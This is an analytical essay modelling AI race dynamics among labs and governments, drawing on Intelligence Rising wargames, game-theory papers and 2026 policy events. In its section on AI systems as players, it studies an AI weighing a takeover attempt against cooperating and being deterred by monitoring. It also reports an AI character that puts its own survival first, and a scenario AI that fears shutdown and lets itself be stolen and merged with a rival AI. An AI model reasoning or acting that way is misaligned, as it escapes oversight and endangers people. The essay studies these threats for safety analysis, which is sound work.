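Governments usually tried to take over companies, or to form partnerships with them, toward the end of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give examples in which China nationalizes Tencent and the United States takes a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. In another, China nationalizes Baidu and gains enough cyber power for a decisive lead. Companies did most of the advanced research, so a government often had to gain control of one to race another government directly. Such races happened in a large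 minority of games.

Takeovers were easier for the Chinese team. The facilitators treated full nationalization as acceptable in China but not in the West, and made American attempts pass extra checks. One modelled opposition in Congress, and another represented a legal challenge by setting the government's soft power against the company's. American attempts were rarer and often ended in a partnership. The US team very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private companies' production for national defence. The facilitators think this was because the companies had so much economic and political influence by then. The extra checks may also explain part of the contrast with China, as a later section discusses.

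The paper sometimes uses "nationalisation" for partnerships too, including in the passage about direct races between states. A codebook needs separate labels for nationalisation and partnerships because they lead to different models.

The facilitators came to think that nationalization, especially alongside an international agreement, was the most effective way to solve the coordination problem. They saw that combination in only a few games, and some of those agreements failed because of deception.

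### What a takeover changes in a model

An entry such as "China nationalizes Baidu" can stand for four separate changes:

- **Players.** The government and the lab become one player. If the government takes over several labs, they all become one player.
- **Payoffs.** The lab's choices now follow the government's aims.
- **Speed.** The lab may gain computing power from the state, or lose researchers who don't want to work for it.
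- **Consent.** The lab may go to court, bargain or refuse, so the takeover may fail.

The baseline race has no government, so the payoffs are the easiest place to start.

### A government that counts the harm

In the baseline race, a disaster leaves both labs with 0, the same as losing. A company might value the two outcomes equally, but a government also has to answer for the people who are hurt. Let H be the harm to those people, which the government subtracts from its payoff after a disaster, whoever caused it.

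Suppose a government runs lab A. The chance of disaster is 0 if both labs are Safe, 0.2 if one is Fast and 0.25 if both are. The government's payoffs are then:

- both Safe: 50
- A Fast, B Safe: 60 − 0.2H
- A Safe, B Fast: 20 − 0.2H
- both Fast: 37.5 − 0.25H

Against a Safe rival, the government has no reason to go Fast if 50 ≥ 60 − 0.2H, which means H ≥ 50. Against a Fast rival, it stays Safe only if 20 − 0.2H > 37.5 − 0.25H, which means H > 350. The second threshold is much higher because, by staying Safe against a Fast rival, the government gives up 17.5 and lowers the chance of disaster only from 25% to 20%.

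| Who runs the labs | Equilibrium | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies | Both Fast | 25% |
| A government with H = 100 and a company | Both Fast | 25% |
| A government with H = 400 and a company | Government Safe, company Fast | 20% |
| Two governments with H = 100 | Both Safe or both Fast | 0 or 25% |

A government with H = 100 that faces a private lab still races, since it gets 12.5 from Fast and 0 from Safe, so nationalizing only one lab doesn't stop the race. If governments with H = 100 run both labs, mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium, but each government will choose Safe only if it thinks the other is at least 56% likely to do the same.

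The games give some support for assigning governments a higher H than companies. Players generally portrayed the AI firms as less responsible than either government, especially near the end, and China as at least as careful as the United States. When China won, safety risks were often as low as the players could make them. But most participants came from Europe and North America, many from groups already interested in AI risk, so H may reflect the players' own concerns. At least one team championed safety in almost every game, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say could come from personal bias or a cynical bid for soft power.

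### A government that fears its rival

Governments also care about who ends up stronger. Let R be what a government loses if its rival finishes first with a working system, such as part of its independence. The rival succeeds with probability 0.5 if both labs are Safe, 0.2 if only the government's lab is Fast, 0.6 if only the rival is Fast, and 0.375 if both are. Subtracting R times these probabilities changes the two thresholds to

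H ≥ 50 + 1.5R against a Safe rival, and

H > 350 + 4.5R against a Fast rival.

A larger R therefore requires a larger H to keep the government Safe. With H = 100, the government stays at mutual Safe only if R is at most about 33. If R is 50, it gets 25 from mutual Safe and 30 from going Fast against a Safe rival, so it races again. At R = 100, it needs an H of 200 to stay at mutual Safe and more than 800 to stay Safe against a rival that goes Fast.

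Only the balance between the two terms matters. On the enmity scale of *Racing to the Precipice*, where a rival's success is worth 1 − e, the government's payoffs give

e = (100 + R) / (100 + H).

The thresholds then become fixed values of e. Mutual Safe is an equilibrium if e is at most 2/3, and Safe is better against a racer if e is below 2/9. Armstrong and colleagues' model can therefore represent a change in a lab's aims by changing one team's enmity, without a new payoff term. If R exceeds H, e is above 1, a case their model leaves out. The facilitators' experience is a reason to include it, because losing players could regard a rival's deployment as a threat to their state's existence.

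A facilitator can estimate a player's enmity, e, by asking after the game whether they would prefer their rival's safe success or a gamble with a one-in-three chance of their own success and a two-in-three chance of disaster. A player who finds the two equally good has an enmity of 2/3. One who prefers the gamble has a higher enmity and would break mutual Safe.

### Several labs and changes of speed

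A government that takes over more labs has more reason to be cautious, because it controls more of the risk. In the three-lab race from the previous section, a government that runs one lab against two racing companies chooses Safe only if H is above 500. If it runs two labs against one racing company, it chooses Safe for both if H is above 200. If it runs all three, it chooses Safe for them all even if H is 0. Coders should therefore record how many of the labs that could still win remain outside state control.

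Changing the speed of the government's lab can have less intuitive effects. Suppose H is 130 and the government's lab faces a private lab that is Fast. At the usual speeds of 1 when Safe and 4 when Fast, the government prefers Fast. If researchers leave and the Fast speed drops to 2, the government prefers Safe, because racing gains too little to be worth the risk. If seized computing power triples both speeds, to 3 and 12, it also prefers Safe, because a Safe lab now wins often enough to prevent much of the harm. So a takeover that speeds up research doesn't necessarily make the race more dangerous.

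A government can also change labs' speeds without owning any of them. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a written scenario, not a record of play, from the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. In it, two trailing labs merge voluntarily, and shareholders of the smaller one get 40% of the new company. The US president then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of the leading lab's computing power to the merged company, whose AI looks more trustworthy. A committee of officials and company leaders takes over decisions that affect national security. A race model of this scenario needs a government that can move speed from one lab to another and a rule for whose payoff guides the committee's decisions.

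### Resistance and partnerships

If a takeover can fail, the model needs a stage before the race in which the government decides whether to try. Suppose China already runs its lab, and the US government is considering taking over a private American one. Both governments have H = 100 and R = 0, and the US government counts a win by an American lab as its own. If the lab stays private, everyone races and the US government gets 12.5. If the takeover succeeds and both governments then choose Safe, the US government gets 50, which is 37.5 more than it gets if the lab stays private.

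If the takeover attempt has to pass a check with a 40% chance of success, it is worth only 15. A government with other uses for its limited actions might not try, so the shortage of American attempts in the records doesn't show that American players were uninterested. The value also depends on whether the Chinese lab is private too. If it were, it would race whatever happened, the US government would have to race as well, and the takeover would be worth nothing.

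With the same numbers, a lab would resist a takeover because its owners expect 37.5 from the race. The government would gain exactly that much, so it could not compensate them in full and still come out ahead. At H = 200, the takeover is worth 62.5 to the US government, which leaves room for a deal.

A model of a partnership has to specify who controls deployment. In the second section's example, a company that has won by going Fast delays deployment only if its rival's chance q of overtaking it is below 0.25. A government with H = 100 delays if q is below 0.4. It gets 75 − 25 = 50 from deploying and 100 × (1 − q) − 25q from waiting, where 25q is the expected harm from a rival that overtakes and deploys a Fast system.

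When q is between 0.25 and 0.4, the company deploys but the government would have waited. Outside that range they make the same choice, so the modeller can ignore who decides. American partnerships in which the firm kept the decision and the state supplied military protection would behave like private labs at this point in the model, however much the state had paid for. No team delayed in the 43 games, but q was probably above both thresholds, so this doesn't show whether governments have a higher H.

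### When a new actor deserves a place

The thresholds above help explain why teams that could neither do AI research nor govern it barely affected the early free-form games. If a campaign group persuades a government facing a racing company to raise its H from 100 to 300, the government still races, so adding the group to the model would change nothing. But if the group raises H from 40 to 60 in a race between two governments, it makes mutual Safe possible. A new actor is worth adding to the model if it has a real choice to make, aims that no existing player shares, and enough influence to move another player across a threshold.

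The facilitators' observation is an incomplete guide to who has that influence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that their game focuses on big firms even though small startups were developing some of the most innovative AI. Startups enter the game only as outside shocks. They also think a wargame with many more actors would be worthwhile, although they suspect the extra actors might matter only marginally. Two kinds of actor are hard to judge by research capacity and authority alone.

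#### AI systems

In the baseline race, a Fast system causes a disaster one time in four, whatever anyone does after deployment. In the AI Futures exercises, a player instead controls the AI systems. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing that role at a table of about a dozen people, one of whom represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable as the game went on. Dice rolls determined its initial values. Adler's character was not evil, but it would put its own survival before humanity's good if it had to choose.

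Suppose that half of all Fast systems have harmful aims, and that such a system succeeds half the time if it tries to seize control. If they all try, and a failed attempt does no damage, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as before. Now suppose the system can choose, and values control at 1, being shut down at 0 and cooperating at 0.4. With an even chance of success, trying is worth 0.5 to it, so it tries. If better monitoring cuts its chance of success to 0.3, it cooperates and the chance of disaster falls to zero. In a model with no AI player, such systems would still always try, and the chance of disaster would be 15%.

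If labs can only choose Safe or Fast, a fixed probability of 0.25 gives the same answer as making the AI a player, with less work. The AI needs to be a player if the modeller wants to study the effect of monitoring it or offering it rewards for cooperating, because the probability then depends on how the AI responds.

Modelers must also choose how many AI players to include, since a model with only one can't represent conflicts or mergers between AI systems. One participant in the AI Futures session that the AI systems won reported that systems with different instructions often came into conflict with one another. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an AI that fears being shut down lets Chinese hackers steal it, then merges with the leading Chinese AI so that neither can betray the other.

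These games are weaker evidence about AI systems than about governments. Adler points out that a superintelligence could come up with better plans than his, so a human player may miss the most important moves. How often the AI turns against people also depends on dice odds that the organisers choose.

#### Voters

An electorate can replace a player who has computing power and runs a lab, even though it has neither itself. In Intelligence Rising, a die roll decided each US election, and the facilitator adjusted for unrest, the economy and foreign interference. American teams sometimes used their actions only to improve their party's chances.

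A possible change of government can affect the race before it happens. Suppose the US and Chinese governments both have H = 100 and would prefer mutual Safe. China has to commit to a speed before a US election, and the winner might have an H below 50 and go Fast whatever China does. If China thinks such a government has a better than 44% chance of winning, it goes Fast now, even though the present US government would have stayed Safe.

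This example needs only a chance event that changes one player's payoffs. If parties can spend actions on campaigning, the odds have to depend on those actions. Voters become a player only if they respond to what others do, for example by voting out a government after an accident. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that AI decided an election in only a few games, and in those only at the end. They also found that even American players were poor at switching from a president of one party to a president of the other, so the records are weak evidence of how much an election would change H.

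Real elections can also split one player into two. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. Wiblin, a podcast host who favours stronger AI rules, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing. But President Trump can veto bills, and Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. A model with a single payoff for "the US government" would have to average the payoffs of Congress and the president, who can block each other.

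### Governments and frontier labs in late 2026

No published report up to early December 2026 shows the US government taking control of a frontier lab or buying a stake in one, though it has discussed stakes. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading AI companies each give the state 5% of their equity. Anthropic had held no such talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump later said "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic. He pointed to the government's purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel as a model. That purchase came with no board seat.

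A stake like that would change a race model very little. The government would collect part of the prize, but the lab would still choose its own speed. The same applies to sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states and have bought minority shares in American labs.

In January 2024, the Biden administration used compulsory powers under the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In a race model, this requirement is an information rule.

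In 2026, the US government acted against a single lab, Anthropic. The company had asked the Defense Department to agree not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary announced that he would have it designated a supply-chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them 18 days later. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic's lawsuits led one court to permanently block a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the Defense Department remove the company's products from its systems. The judge in California found that the designation was retaliation for public criticism and not a response to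 a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

These measures penalize a lab that remains a separate player. In the baseline race, a penalty for going Fast would have to exceed 17.5 to make a company choose Safe against a racing rival. If the company thought it had an even chance of overturning the penalty in court, the penalty would have to exceed 35. The penalties in 2026 punished a lab for keeping restrictions on its models, so they discouraged caution.

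Officials may also use such powers as a threat. In November, senior Pentagon officials reportedly discussed using the Defense Production Act to press the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays the report and a Pentagon official's denial that the conversations took place. Nvidia isn't a frontier lab, but a power that can affect a company without being used would leave little trace in a record of moves.

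Oversight of the labs themselves remained mostly voluntary. A June order gave agencies early access to some models but no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In October, the head of a new federal task force said it was considering mandatory incident reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

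The games portray governments as careful and firms as reckless, which fits these events poorly. Trump rejected calls to slow down in September, citing competition with China, and said "Whoever wins AI wins", which suggests a large R. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article. Companies in Intelligence Rising also urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves, so a coder should give more weight to choices that involve a sacrifice. The Axios article also reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

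Suppose two labs had both come to value harm at H = 100, and each stayed Safe because the other did. If a government with H = 100 and R = 100 took over one of them, the government would need an H of 200 to stay at mutual Safe, so it would go Fast. The other lab would then go Fast too, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 25%.

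## Secrecy and public disclosure

In the example that closed the last section, each lab stays Safe because the other does, which is possible only if each can tell what the other is doing. In the baseline race neither can, because each lab chooses once without seeing its rival's choice. Players of strategy games work hard to hide their own projects and uncover those of other players.

### What players hid and what they revealed

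In most of the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, teams used underhanded methods in private while posing as honest and denouncing one another in public. Allowing secret moves encourages this. The number of secret projects in a game's record may therefore reflect the game's design as much as what labs would do.

In the games, hiding a project didn't protect it, and whether secret research succeeded often depended on who was better at hacking or at defending against hackers. In one example, the US government and Microsoft together attack a secret Tencent project. In another, the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals at Western AI firms for research secrets. Companies also spied, though less than governments did. Players who had neglected security sometimes discovered near the end of the game that a rival had taken everything they had built.

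Some companies also hid how little they spent on safety. Audits could have exposed this, but players rarely prioritized them, perhaps because each audit used one of a government's two policy actions for the turn.

The facilitators found that building up military forces could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, and they suggest this may be because military forces were harder to hide. But players also seemed to think that using cyber power broke fewer norms, so the two differ in more than secrecy.

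Some research was public, and when all of it was, technology companies almost always ended up racing. Late in the game, a published breakthrough could let several teams finish on the final turn, whether a team made it or the facilitator introduced it as an independent discovery.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A coder could label many of these moves "transparency", but they belong in different parts of a model.

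| Act | Example from Intelligence Rising | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing one's own capability | A company researches advanced AI openly, so rivals learn how close it is | Information |
| Revealing one's safety work | Firms put researchers on joint safety projects | Information, and sometimes speed or payoffs |
| Exposing a rival | A team publicly denounces another's conduct | Information, and payoffs if someone responds |
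| Publishing the technology | A research breakthrough becomes public and several firms use it | Speed |

**Capability.** A claim and a demonstration can have different effects. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 of factories turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would give up the race. The Americans couldn't check the claim, believed they were behind, and built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Anyone could verify the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, and it showed the Americans that they were only slightly behind. Coders should therefore record whether the audience could check what a team revealed.

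Publishing safety methods changes the payoffs of the race, whereas showing a rival that one is Safe changes only what the rival knows. Publication can make disaster more or less likely, depending on what the methods do. Suppose Fast systems cause a disaster with probability 0.45. Mutual Safe is then an equilibrium, because a lab that switches to Fast gets 80 × 0.55 = 44 instead of 50. If a lab publishes a method that halves the risk to 0.225, switching yields 62, so both labs race. If they had both been Safe, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 22.5%.

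A method that makes careful work quicker has the opposite effect. If a Fast lab in the original baseline race beats a Safe one only 60% of the time instead of 80%, going Fast against a Safe rival yields 45, less than the 50 from staying Safe. Against a Fast rival, Safe yields 40 and Fast 37.5. Both labs therefore choose Safe. An entry such as "publishes safety research" therefore needs to specify whether the research made recklessness less dangerous or careful work quicker.

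**Exposing a rival.** If lab A discovers that lab B is cheating, A can respond without telling anyone. Announcing the discovery matters only if a third party acts on it, such as a government that withdraws a contract. In a model with only two labs, there is nobody else to inform. Coders should note who learned of the exposure and what they did, because the payoffs don't change unless someone responds.

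**Publishing the technology.** Take the speeds from the three-lab race, 1 for Safe and 4 for Fast, and suppose a breakthrough makes lab A twelve times as fast as lab B. Lab A then does best with Safe even if B goes Fast. It wins 12 races in 16, for an expected payoff of 75, against 69 from Fast. Lab B goes Fast and gets 18.75, and the chance of disaster is only 6.25%. If the breakthrough becomes public, both labs are back in the baseline race. Each goes Fast and gets 37.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 25%.

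Theft also changes speed, but the victim may not know. If B steals the breakthrough unnoticed, A stays Safe while B races at the same level of technology. B gets 60, A gets 20, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If A finds out and races too, the chance rises to 25%. An operation that monitors a company's research and copies it, like the Chinese government operation against Alphabet that the facilitators describe, should therefore have two entries, one for information and one for speed.

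Another danger arises when several teams finish together. In Intelligence Rising, each team rolled separately for safety, and the game ended badly if any system was unsafe. If each Fast system has the baseline's 0.25 probability of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 44% with two such systems and 58% with three. The baseline race includes only the risk from the winner's system, so it would understate the effect of a late publication.

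Closing a gap can also make the laggard more willing to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This exchange works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

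One announcement can combine several of these acts. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a staged race in which a firm that completes an early stage decides whether to disclose it. Disclosure gives the rival some of the technology, but a firm may still disclose to show its strength, drive out a cautious competitor, or prevent others from patenting the idea. A coder who sees only "publishes result" would not know which of these motives the firm had.

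### The value of being observed

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce the coordination problem. The baseline race can show how much of that problem arises because competitors can't see what the others are doing.

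Suppose the race lasts for some time, and each part of it adds to a lab's payoff at the rate given in the payoff table. Both labs start Safe and plan to stay Safe unless they notice the other going Fast. A lab that cheats from the start earns at a rate of 60 until its rival notices. The rival then goes Fast too, since that gives it 37.5 instead of 20, and both earn 37.5 for the rest of the race. If h is the share of the race during which the cheating stays hidden, it pays when

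60h + 37.5(1 − h) > 50,

which means h > 12.5/22.5, or about 56%. A lab that can hide for only half the race gets 48.75, so it would have done better to stay Safe.

If cheating can stay hidden for the whole race, each lab expects the other to cheat and both end up with 37.5. If cheating would be discovered soon enough, both can stay at 50. Each lab would therefore give up as much as 12.5 to have both of them inspected. Inspection removes a lab's chance to get 60 by cheating alone, but without inspection its rival would cheat too, so it would never have had that chance.

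If inspections either expose a cheat at the start or never do, they need to succeed only 44% of the time to deter cheating. How long cheating must stay hidden to be worthwhile also depends on how dangerous racing is. With a disaster probability of 0.1 instead of 0.25, cheating is worthwhile if it stays hidden for more than 19% of the race. At 0.3 it must stay hidden for 71%, and above 0.375 it is never worthwhile.

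This calculation assumes that the labs don't know when the race will end. Suppose they do, and that detecting cheating takes a tenth of the race. A lab then gains by starting to cheat at any point in the last 18% of the race, because little time remains for its rival's response to hurt it. A lab that foresees this has a reason to go Fast earlier, its rival has a reason to go earlier still, and the agreement can unravel back to the start. Intelligence Rising has a final turn, so its players face this problem.

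### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can react to each other throughout. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

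The more capable firm sets the frontier. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and its rate (the hazard) stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. The gap between the two firms doesn't affect this risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the frontier is already above the threshold when the firms pause, the danger remains until safety catches up.

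Before a disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, two tied firms at the threshold advance at speed g, the same speed as safety. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it.

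The boundaries between their results are easiest to see if the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Two tied firms that slow from 1 to g together each give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and avoid a hazard of λ. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Now take a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down alone, it gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress eats into its profit either way. Racing therefore remains its best reply as long as

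λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They divide the possible races into three regions:

- **Below 0.5**, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has tied firms pacing forever.
- **Between 0.5 and 1**, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and two tied firms would both prefer pacing.
- **Above 1**, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

These results assume that strategies depend only on the current state of the race. If the hazard grows with distance, a single "effective hazard", calculated from the value of racing to the firms, replaces λ.

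In the middle region, a firm can't reach the better outcome by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples there, with the same α, β and g and an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit if it waits for its rival to catch up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. If two tied firms paced forever, each would get 0.4. Like the baseline race with a disaster probability between 0.375 and 0.6, this region has two equilibria.

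Faster safety progress favours pacing because it lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9. Like the published method that makes careful work quicker, it lets firms that pace advance faster. A lower hazard favours racing, like the method that makes recklessness less dangerous. But safety progress can't rule out a race by itself, because racing can still be an equilibrium when g is almost 1 if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

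### A lag before rivals can see

So far each firm has always known the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps each new model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it, which makes it visible to everyone. A firm that stops pacing can therefore race for time L before its rival notices. By then it leads by (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead permanently because both firms race at the same speed from then on.

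In the middle region, pacing survives only if L is no longer than a certain limit. The table gives this limit for the numbers above, calculated from their formula with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3. The unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
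| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Above 1 | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, the cheat is 0.3 units ahead when its rival starts to race. Its profits are then about 36% higher than if the two had begun racing together, which is just enough to cancel the extra risk. As in the baseline race, greater danger allows a longer period of hiding.

The model's lag delays profit and danger along with visibility, so the table describes only firms that hold back their models. Modeling a lab that profits from a secret model or endangers people with it would take a different calculation. Seeing each other's work sooner makes pacing possible, but racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so firms that expect a race will still race.

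Two months earlier, in their July paper, Fudenberg and Koh had modeled firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger in this model comes only from pushing the frontier further, not from existing capability. The race ends at a definite point if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, but racing until disaster can become an equilibrium if that news travels too slowly.

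They also let each firm suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. In that range, somewhat faster detection can make things worse. Each firm would like to see its rival stop first, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting, so the equilibrium in which both stop immediately can disappear. That equilibrium returns when detection becomes faster still.

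### When knowing a rival's capability adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests the opposite. The first section covered its simplest case, in which no team knows any team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also model cases in which each team knows its own capability or every team's.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the lead Δ of the best team over the second-best matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s, the probability that its AI causes no disaster. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level of safety, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1), the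 leader's AI causes a disaster 90% of the time if the lead is 0.1 and 20% of the time if the lead is 0.8.

If a team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity e | Capability ceiling µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
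|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse for them to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on how much capability matters (µ). When teams know only their own, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means every other team is weak too, and this quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. When all capabilities are public, a close second is enough to make the winner reckless, and close races remain fairly common at high µ.

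Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and µ are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

In their model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let a lower score sometimes win, depending on a number m called decisiveness. At m = 2, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time, and at m = 50 it wins 99% of the time. When m is low, luck decides most races, and a state gains little by cutting corners.

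They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at m = 6. Below that, openness is safer, because two well-matched states have little reason to take risks for a small lead, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing. The harm from openness may be slight even at very high m. When the higher score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give about a 49.5% chance of disaster for the same µ and enmity, whether knowledge is public or private.

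The theory comes with four historical examples, one for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. South Africa hid its nuclear programme from 1971 until it dismantled its weapons around 1990, and did not set off a race with rivals who might have been close behind. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, many states know that they are far behind and don't try to catch up. The other two examples are the missile race and Sputnik. All four fit the model, but they are weaker evidence for it than a sample of races collected without regard to it.

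Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, as they do when several teams finish together. A state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In the first section's case of two teams with full enmity and µ = 1, each chose safety of 0.5. If both systems count equally, each chooses 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The states become more careless here, whereas in the earlier calculation with two Fast systems the extra danger came only from having two chances of failure.

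### Capabilities and choices

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the players learn different things in different models. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, teams learn how capable their rivals happened to be at the start, then all choose their level of safety once, at the same time. They can therefore see how close the race is, and in a close race a cautious team is more likely to lose. The information can't help anyone keep a promise, because no one can respond to a breach.

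In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms start with known capabilities, which are equal in the analysis of the lag. As the race proceeds, each firm learns whether the other is keeping pace and can respond by racing. The model doesn't capture the effect of learning that a race is close, because the firms already know that it is.

The two models also have different prizes. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* wins the whole prize even if it finishes just ahead, so a tiny lead is worth a large risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously, and a small lead raises those profits only a little. A modeller should check which kind of prize the players of a game were competing for before borrowing either result.

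A single disclosure in a game can have both effects. Suppose two labs each learn that the other's secret model is nearly as good as its own. If they have agreed to keep to a safe pace and both models are within the agreed limits, the news supports the agreement. If they have no agreement, or expect it to collapse, the same news makes each more willing to cut corners. The entry for the move should include what the players had already promised, and coders could compare how teams behaved after good news about a rival's compliance and after bad news about a rival's strength.

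### Disclosure by an outside evaluator

In the models above, facts come out through the labs or after a set delay, but in 2026 some came from elsewhere. In May, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, published a *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment covering February and March of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Fudenberg and Koh cite it when they describe the gap between the capabilities firms have deployed and those they keep to themselves. They suggest a firm could benefit from committing to let an embedded evaluator such as METR track its internal progress, because this would shorten the lag.

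Treating the evaluator as a shorter lag is enough if it always finds the same things and always publishes them. But an evaluator makes choices and depends on the labs for access. Suppose one catches 60% of cheats at the start of the baseline race. If it publishes every finding, cheating yields 46.5 on average, and both labs do better by staying Safe. If it publishes only 70% of its findings because it fears losing access, the chance of exposure falls to 42%. Cheating then yields about 50.6, slightly more than staying Safe.

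A two-player model could include the 42% as a fixed number, but it couldn't show how that number changes when a lab threatens to withdraw access or a government guarantees it. To show this, the model has to make the evaluator a player with a choice about publishing and something to lose. Facilitators sometimes play a similar role when they announce an independent discovery. Coders should mark these announcements as the facilitator's move, since no team chose to reveal anything.

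An evaluator could also confirm that a lab is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its best model is, whereas the lab itself would reveal both. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would give the rival the information it needs to keep pacing. It would also hide how small the leader's margin is, and knowing this makes teams reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A race model with such an evaluator therefore needs separate information rules for what labs do and how capable they are.

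## Sudden defection and attacks on the leader

Even if an outside evaluator confirms that a lab is keeping to an agreed pace, the lab can break the agreement later. Only a few games of Intelligence Rising produced an agreement to slow down radically transformative AI or to develop it jointly, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that defections from these agreements were common. Usually at least one team with a lot of AI research capacity defected. When teams drafted an agreement in a hurry near the end of the game, defections often led to cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes.

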